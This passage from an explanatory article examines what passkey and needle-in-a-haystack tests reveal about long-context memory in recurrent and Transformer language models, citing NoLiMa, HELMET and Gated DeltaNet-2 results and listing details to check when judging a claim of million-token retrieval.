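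Most needle tests also reuse the needle's wording in the question. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes this overlap. In one example, the needle is a sentence about a character who lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the model must name the character who has been to Dresden. The needle and the question share almost no words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99.3% in short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models fell below half their short-text scores.

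Questions like this could be especially hard for a recurrent model. Before the question appears, the model would have to store the sentence under a key that a question about Dresden will match. A passkey score can't show whether the model can do this, because the passkey question repeats the exact words that come before the number in the text.

### Do needle scores predict performance on real documents?

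*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) found that simple needle tests do not reliably predict how well a model does on applied tasks, such as summarizing, answering questions about long documents and citing sources. It evaluated 59 long-context models on seven kinds of tasks, and most of the models had perfect scores on simple needle tests. The problem is mainly with the easy versions of the test, because some harder synthetic tests correlate well with applied tasks. *HELMET* uses these harder tests, which include finding one needle among many similar ones, returning several values for one key, and looking up entries in a long list.

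*Gated DeltaNet-2* compares recurrent models that each have 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on the same data with the same recipe, at a length of 4,000 tokens. The table gives their scores in percent at 2,000 tokens. FDA tests how well models extract facts from documents, and the last column averages FDA and five other tests with real documents.

| Model | Passkey | UUID in essays | FDA | Six document tests |
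|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 100 | 38.6 | 14.5 | 26.8 |
| Mamba-3 | 99.0 | 35.6 | 11.1 | 27.0 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 100 | 54.2 | 18.5 | 28.1 |
| Mamba-3, MIMO | 99.8 | 72.4 | 17.4 | 28.4 |
| KDA | 100 | 63.2 | 14.9 | 28.7 |
| Gated DeltaNet-2 | 100 | 89.8 | 20.0 | 29.9 |
| Transformer | 100 | 94.8 | 54.8 | 38.1 |

Nothing in the passkey scores suggests that the Transformer extracts more than twice as many facts as the best recurrent model. The UUID scores are more informative. They rank the six recurrent models in the same order as the document scores except for two swapped neighboring pairs, even though the document scores span just three points. But they don't predict the gap between the recurrent models and the Transformer. Gated DeltaNet-2 scores within five points of the Transformer on UUIDs but 35 points below it on FDA.

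Passkey tests can even reverse the ranking that document tests give. In the same study, a hybrid of Gated DeltaNet and sliding-window attention averaged 39.1% on the document tests, while the pure recurrent model averaged 28.1%. On passkeys at 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored 47.2% and the pure recurrent model scored 100%. The hybrid's attention window covers 2,000 tokens, which is enough for the shortened documents but only half of the passkey text.

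Answering questions about documents is also an imperfect test of memory. On TriviaQA, the recurrent models scored between 58.1% and 61.4% and the Transformer scored 58.1%, probably because a model can answer many trivia questions from what it learned in training. Ghriss and Chakraborty also counted an answer as correct if it contained the right words anywhere, which favors long answers. On SQuAD, Gated DeltaNet scored 29.3% with answers averaging 132 tokens, the Transformer scored 16.0% with 54 tokens, and KATA-M1 scored 4.1% with 11 tokens. The lengths come from only 20 examples per task, but they suggest that Gated DeltaNet's lead is weak evidence of better memory.

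### What training on passkeys changes

A model trained on passkey prompts may learn only to spot the number and ignore the filler, so success at 256,000 tokens proves little more about its memory than success at 16,000. This skill doesn't always carry over to other retrieval tasks. DeciMamba's document retrieval failed at much shorter lengths than its passkey retrieval.

Chen and colleagues' Mamba-2, which had no passkey training, is stronger evidence, even though they chose the saved copy with the best passkey score.

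Brief extra training can extend a recurrent model's range far beyond its training length, so Buitrago Ruiz and Gu argue that researchers comparing new designs can concentrate on performance within that length. If they are right, a passkey score at a million tokens partly reflects whether the model had this extra training, and two models of the same design could score 0% and 100%.

### What the test is good for

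The passkey test takes little compute, and Yen and colleagues say needle tests are easy to use and give full control over the needle's position. The tests also work on base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions and which many other long-context benchmarks can't evaluate.

Because the passkey is random, a model also can't produce it from prior knowledge and must have read it in the text to return it correctly. By contrast, as the text grew in RULER's question-answering tasks, Yi-34B's accuracy fell toward the level it reached with no documents, so its remaining correct answers may have come from its training.

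The test is simple, so a collapse in retrieval is easy to see. The Transformer DBRX found every passkey at 32,000 tokens and none at 64,000. This kind of failure does not always show up in perplexity.

The passkey task is also a useful control for harder tests. DeltaNet scored 18.6% at retrieving numbers from essays, which could have meant that it can't keep a number for 4,000 tokens or doesn't understand the question. Its 99.0% score on passkeys rules out both explanations and leaves the essays as the likely cause. Hsieh and colleagues similarly recommend RULER as a whole as a convenient check on behavior, but say it shouldn't take precedence over more realistic tests.

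### How to read "100% passkey accuracy at one million tokens"

Suppose a company announces this result for a new recurrent model. Its meaning depends on eight details:

| Ask about | Stronger evidence | Weaker evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training length | 4,000 tokens: the state stayed usable at 250 times that length | A million tokens: the model did what it had practiced |
| Passkey training | None: the model learned to keep the number from ordinary text | Fine-tuning on passkeys: it may have learned only to spot them |
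| Filler | Varied prose with other numbers in it | Five repeated sentences |
| Trials | 500: the true success rate is at least about 99.3% | 20: it could be as low as 83% |
| Depths | Evenly spaced, including the very start | Random and few, or mostly near the end |
| Scoring | The model writes the whole number itself, and only an exact match counts | Teacher forcing, or credit for a number anywhere in a long answer |
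| State size | Constant and stated, with no KV cache | A hybrid, whose attention layers may have found the number |
| Baseline | A Transformer at a length it can handle | A Transformer far beyond its training length |

The baseline can be the most misleading part of a passkey comparison. In *Gated DeltaNet-2*, the new recurrent model found 97.8% of passkeys at 8,000 tokens and the Transformer found none, but both found all of them at 2,000 tokens. The result at 8,000 tokens is a practical advantage for the recurrent model, but not evidence that it retains more information than the Transformer.

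Now suppose the company gives the details. The model has no attention layers, and its state holds 17 million numbers. It was trained on 4,000-token texts and then fine-tuned on passkeys. Each of the 20 trials hid a passkey at a random depth in repeated filler, and the model had to write out the exact number.

Even if a model passes all 20 trials, its true success rate could be 83%. Because the passkey is placed at random depths, a model that had lost the first tenth of every text would still pass all 20 trials with a probability of 0.9^20, or 12%. With 500 trials, that would be practically impossible. The passkey would also fit into a single 16-bit number, one 17-millionth of the state. The result therefore supports only the claim that, after training on this task, the model usually keeps one clearly marked number through a million tokens of repeated filler.

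The result would support a stronger conclusion if the model had no passkey training and found all 500 numbers in varied prose, at depths from the start to the end. It would then show that the model can keep a number through a million tokens of changing text, which would be impressive for a model trained on texts of 4,000 tokens. But the model would still have had to recall only one number per text. To find out how much it can remember, the company would have to keep the text length fixed and add more entries, as in a phonebook, until accuracy fell.
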